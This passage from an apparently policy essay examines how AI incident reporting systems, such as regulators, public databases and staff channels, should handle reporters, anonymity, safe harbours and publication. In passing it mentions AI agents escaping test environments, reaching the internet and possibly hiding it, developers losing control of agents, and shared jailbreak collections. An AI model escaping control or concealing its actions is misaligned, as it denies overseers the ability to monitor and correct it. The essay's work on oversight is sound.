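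### Would wider laws flood regulators or expose secrets?

The main practical objection to wider reporting is that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators. AI agents often behave oddly in tests, and a company afraid of a fine might report every instance. Some American companies similarly over-reported after the SEC's rule on cyberattacks took effect.

The volume of reports seems manageable, at least for frontier developers. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a dozen developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 960 reports a year, about a tenth of what NASA receives from aviation workers in a month. AI incidents would take longer to understand than a missed taxiway sign, so the state would need technical staff. It could ask for a few lines about each near miss and a full account only of the serious ones.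 According to Ziosi and colleagues, the choices California still has to make include how to sort incoming information about incidents.

Extending the law to every clinic and bank that uses AI would be much harder, and the objection is stronger there. But protecting more employees doesn't require the same expansion. Bullock and Arnold point out that a ban on retaliation creates no paperwork, since a company only has to refrain from punishing people. The ban could produce more tips, but a regulator can set aside a weak tip more easily than it can discover an incident nobody mentioned.

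Trade secrets are a more serious worry. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Public disclosures might also help criminals reproduce a dangerous capability. These are strong reasons not to protect someone who posts model weights online, even if they describe it as whistleblowing.

They are weaker reasons to keep an incident from a regulator. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, and only officials who need to know can see reports about internal use. According to Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, states could also share reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials can still leak, and a list of ways to get past AI companies' controls would attract hackers.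 But the engineer could describe the weekend escape without revealing how her company trained the model. The state would need to know when the agent left, how it got out, what it did and whether it tried to hide.

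## How AI incident databases should handle reporters and their reports

Until California publishes its first yearly summary in 2027, people who study AI incidents depend mostly on public databases. Volunteers, researchers and an international organisation compile these largely from the news, and few entries come from people who work at the company responsible. To attract reports from those people, a database's operators have to decide who reads the reports, who learns the reporters' names and how much the public sees.

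### Where the entries come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it before it appears. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that few people do. In May 2024 the database held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and anonymous submitters another 15%. Reporting is voluntary and brings no reward. AIAAIC, a separate collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, works in much the same way but keeps its contributors' details private.

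The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record "publicly documented allegations" of harm or near harm, without ruling on every factual claim. For the first source on a new incident, it ranks court filings, regulators' notices and other primary documents highest, independent journalism next, and firsthand social media posts last. An engineer who wanted to add an incident known only to her team would therefore have to make it public first, which is probably the step she fears most.

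The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news coverage and doesn't yet take submissions from the public. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD accepts that this probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

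In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three collections and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. For 1,901 of these, the researchers could check what the companies involved had told American investors before and after the incident. The companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings. They may have disclosed others in a blog post or to a different regulator, but a database built from investor filings would miss nearly all of these incidents.

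### What the news leaves out

Employees' fear for their careers mostly doesn't affect collections built on news reports, because a patient's relatives or a police officer can describe an AI failure to a journalist without risking a job at the company that caused it. But some stories, such as that of the German wiki, still rely partly on insiders.

News coverage also requires an event that outsiders can see. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only an event that "becomes public". Atherton and McGregor normally exclude model errors that are confined to testing and have no consequences, so the AI Incident Database leaves out much of what a developer's own staff notice.

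The database accepts near misses, but usually only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It counts a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The 38 wrongly renewed prescriptions that pharmacists caught would probably qualify. They probably wouldn't if the agent's own safety check had stopped them, though engineers could learn just as much from the fault.

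This rule is reasonable for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with trivial errors, but it would work poorly for an early warning system because harmless events are much more common than harmful ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

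California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, which provides a rare chance to compare compulsory records with news-based ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never gained more than four incidents in a month. That gap is not very worrying, since journalists have little reason to cover minor collisions. The low correlation between the two series, only 0.12, is more worrying because it suggests that the press does not cover a steady share of collisions. Without a steady share, the database cannot reliably show whether collisions are becoming more common.

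### Confidential exchanges between companies

Companies can also share incidents privately. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs an AI Incident Sharing scheme that accepts incidents from anyone and passes anonymised data to a group of trusted contributors. Christina Liaghati of MITRE said that organisations could share attacks on their systems without worrying about their reputations, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). The form also has few required fields, which should help people who are short of time.

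The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has a narrower exchange. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and information about security flaws, though outsiders can't tell how much the members hold back.

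In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that information sharing and incident reporting have different purposes, and that confusing them could produce a system that does neither well. The distinction is fair, since a company can warn its rivals about a new jailbreak without admitting that anyone used it to cause harm. But by the same reasoning, sharing with rivals doesn't replace reporting to a government.

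Both exchanges mainly address a company's fear of embarrassment or of losing its secrets. They offer much less to an engineer whose managers want an incident kept quiet.

### Who should receive a report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studied nine American industries and concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A regulator that can fine companies is well placed to hold them to account. A body without the power to punish, like the one that receives pilots' reports, will probably receive more reports but can do less about them. People who want to compel disclosure will therefore prefer the regulator, while those who want to remove blame will prefer the body that cannot punish.

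According to the paper, regulators may also avoid asking for reports if a large number would make them look bad. A separate body has less reason to worry about that.

Independence alone does not make a reporting system work. The American rail regulator copied the pilots' system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and share little about how they build their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary schemes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A reporting channel for AI staff should therefore accept reports even if the employer has not agreed to take part.

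Some evidence also supports making companies report to someone with legal powers. The same paper cites research by Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, even if the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13%. A duty to report may therefore achieve much less if companies can use an exemption to avoid it.

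*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes that India require telecoms companies to report high-risk AI failures to an existing government body. Agarwal and Nene note that operators are often reluctant to disclose such failures because doing so could damage their reputation. Anonymising the data would reduce that worry, but it would also keep customers from learning which operator had failed them.

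### Who knows the reporter's name

Anonymous reporting seems safest for engineers and may encourage them to come forward, but investigators can't call the reporter with follow-up questions. After an AI incident, they may need to ask which version of the model was running, what permissions it had and whether the logs still exist. A confidential report lets them ask, though someone then holds a name that could leak. The answers can give investigators a fuller account that is easier to verify, which matters to anyone who wants to hold the company responsible.

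A case number and password can provide some of the benefits of both anonymous and confidential reporting, because an engineer can log in to answer questions without identifying herself. A confidential phone call also appeals to people who think lack of time deters reporters more than fear does, because the investigator can fill in the form.

If the recipient keeps names, a hacker might steal them or a court might order their release. Deleting them after the follow-up questions, as NASA does with pilots' names, removes both risks. An engineer who reports an incident would need a dated receipt, like the one pilots get, in case she later has to prove she reported it. Early deletion makes it harder to pay her, because someone has to know who she is. It therefore suits those who want to remove blame better than those who want to reward insiders. A lawyer could hold her name instead, as happens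 with some anonymous tips to the SEC.

Before deleting identifying details from a report, the recipient should check whether the company or a journalist has already described the same incident. Reports are much harder to match once those details are gone, and without matching them there is no good way to estimate how many incidents remain hidden.

### Why removing a name may not hide someone on a team of five

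Suppose a database publishes this entry: "On a Sunday, an engineer at a large AI developer noticed that a test agent had reached the internet." Her manager recognises the test, which five people worked on. Two of them were working that Sunday, and the company's access records show that only one opened the agent's network logs.

The engineer would have reason to worry even if the manager could only narrow the search to the five names. A manager doesn't need proof to give someone a dull project. They may suspect whoever complained last time and punish that person for a report somebody else wrote.

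Replacing a report's description with a few standard categories can still leave the reporter identifiable. Suppose the database holds 200 reports and publishes four facts about each, with five possible answers per fact. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible combinations, so many reports could have a combination that no other report shares. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that rare combinations can identify the source. It suggests adjusting the amount of detail to the use, so that the public sees less than a court or someone trying to reproduce the incident would.

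A database could publish a combination of details only after ten reports share it, and delay publication by several months. Outsiders would then find it harder to identify the company, but the manager would still have only five suspects. The engineer is better hidden when more people know about the incident. If the company had circulated an account of it to 300 engineers, any of them could have told the database. Requiring companies to share incidents internally would therefore also help protect people who report them outside.

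Investigators can give the engineer away too. If they ask for the network logs from that Sunday, the manager will guess that somebody talked. Requesting all the logs for the quarter as part of a routine inspection would be safer.

### What a safe harbour should cover

A broad safe harbour encourages candour but lets more people avoid responsibility. In a survey cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Stated intentions are weak evidence, but the result fits the view that removing blame brings more reports. The paper also finds general agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, which is the easiest case because there is no victim to compensate.

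A safe harbour for staff should cover honest mistakes and bind the employer as well as the regulator. It should protect the person who files the report, not the company. Otherwise, a company that discovered a serious incident could ask an employee to report it and then claim immunity. Supporters of compulsory disclosure could accept a safe harbour with this limit, since the company would still have to report the incident and hand over its logs.

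### What to publish and what to tell the reporter

Publishing company names can make people safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a manager whose company has just appeared in the news has more reason to find out who reported the incident.

A database can reduce this conflict by warning about a flaw before it names the company involved. Other companies with the same flaw need the warning within days, but they don't need to know whose system failed first, so the database can withhold the name until investigators have established what happened. Advocates of compulsory disclosure will want that delay to be short, because a company may fix a problem faster when its customers know about it. Advocates of removing blame will prefer not to name the company at all if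 the information came from its staff.

Feedback on reports creates less conflict between candour and accountability. It encourages people to report again and shows the public that the recipient acts on reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident reporting partly by whether official records show how authorities received or handled specific AI incidents. Publishing such records would help answer the complaint that reporting changes nothing. That complaint is central to the view that fear is not the main cause of silence.

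The recipient can't always tell the engineer everything, because an investigation may involve other people's confidential reports, but it can at least confirm that someone has read her report and say whether anything changed. If she reported anonymously, she could look this up with her case number. Sidhu and colleagues find little research on how to support people who report AI incidents voluntarily, so nobody yet knows how much difference such updates would make.

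### How counting reports can mislead

Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in a year. The first reports 60 of them and the second reports 10. In a ranking by number of reports, the first company looks six times as dangerous. If customers or regulators rely on the ranking, the first company learns to report less. Ranking the hospital units in Edmondson's study by recorded errors could have misled people in the same way, since units with better managers recorded more errors.

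An audit can correct the ranking. Suppose auditors randomly sample each company's logs and find 20 incidents at each. The first company had already reported 12, and the second had reported two. Publishing those shares, 60% and 10%, would reward the more honest company.

Incident totals also need context. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, OpenAI had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. That could mean its products are less safe, but it could also reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how closely journalists follow the company. For self-driving cars, California also collects the number of miles driven, which makes it possible to calculate incidents per mile. Developers could similarly report how many tasks their agents carried out.

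Overlapping sources can help to estimate how many incidents a company had in total. Suppose employees file 60 internal reports in a year. Outsiders find 30 incidents, of which 20 also appear in the internal reports. The employees therefore caught two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If they caught two-thirds of all incidents, their 60 reports imply a total of 90:

**60 × 30 ÷ 20 = 90**

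Together, the two lists contain 70 different incidents (60 + 30 − 20), so the estimate implies that another 20 are on neither list. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The method accounts for incidents that both groups missed by chance, but not for those that neither group could have reported. If another 60 incidents happened during internal tests, on teams whose managers punish anyone who writes one down, outsiders wouldn't see them and employees would be too afraid to report them. The formula's inputs wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 90, although the true total would be 150. The company's capture rate would appear to be 67% when it was really 40%.

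Fear makes this error more likely, because an engineer who is afraid to use the company's own reporting system is probably also afraid to call a journalist. Dramatic incidents also tend to reach both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

The estimate can also be too high. If the person comparing the lists recognised only 15 of the 20 matches, the formula would give 120. News databases are prone to missing matches. The OECD warns that its monitor is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

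A random audit of company logs would be a better second source than the news, because auditors can examine tests that no outsider saw. Auditors would still miss anything the company did not log.

### One channel for companies and another for staff

It is hard for one reporting system to both encourage candour and hold companies to account, so it makes sense to build two. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a separate agency to investigate incidents. A simpler version could have one channel for companies and another for their staff.

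| Choice | Company reports | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, because the law requires it | Employees and contractors, if they choose to |
| What they report | Serious incidents and specified near misses | Any incident, near miss or hazard |
| Who receives the report | A regulator that can impose fines | A separate body that cannot punish anyone |
| Names | The regulator knows which company it is | The body deletes the reporter's name after follow-up |
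| Safe harbour | None for hiding an incident | The report cannot be used to punish an honest mistake |
| Publication | A summary naming the company, after an investigation | Warnings that do not name the company |
| Feedback | The regulator's findings | Updates through a case number |

In the prescription case, the company would have to tell the regulator that 41 wrong renewals had put a patient in hospital. The engineer could separately tell the staff body that she had confused two settings with nearly identical names. The staff body could then warn other developers about the confusing names without identifying her or her employer.

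Comparing the two channels would also help reveal concealment. Suppose the staff body hears about eight agents that escaped from tests, but companies have told the regulator about only three. The staff body could tell the regulator about the difference without saying where any of the reports came from. The regulator would then have a reason to inspect several companies, including some that had done nothing wrong.

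The design is hardest to apply when an employee reports a serious danger that her company is hiding. Suppose the agent is still renewing cancelled prescriptions and the engineer's managers have decided to say nothing. If the staff body tells the regulator, her managers may work out who reported it, and other employees may stop trusting the channel. But if it stays silent, it knowingly leaves patients in danger.

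The best reply is to make an exception for serious and imminent danger, and to explain it at the top of the reporting form. The staff body would give the regulator the facts but not the engineer's name, and would warn her first if there was time. The regulator could then order the company to stop the agent, and could collect its own evidence from the logs. With only five people on her team, her managers might still guess who filed the report, so a ban on retaliation would have to protect her from the moment she filed it.

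Some employees would decide not to report after reading the exception, and they might be the ones who knew about the most serious dangers. But promising complete secrecy would not protect the patients either, because the staff body could not act on what it learned.
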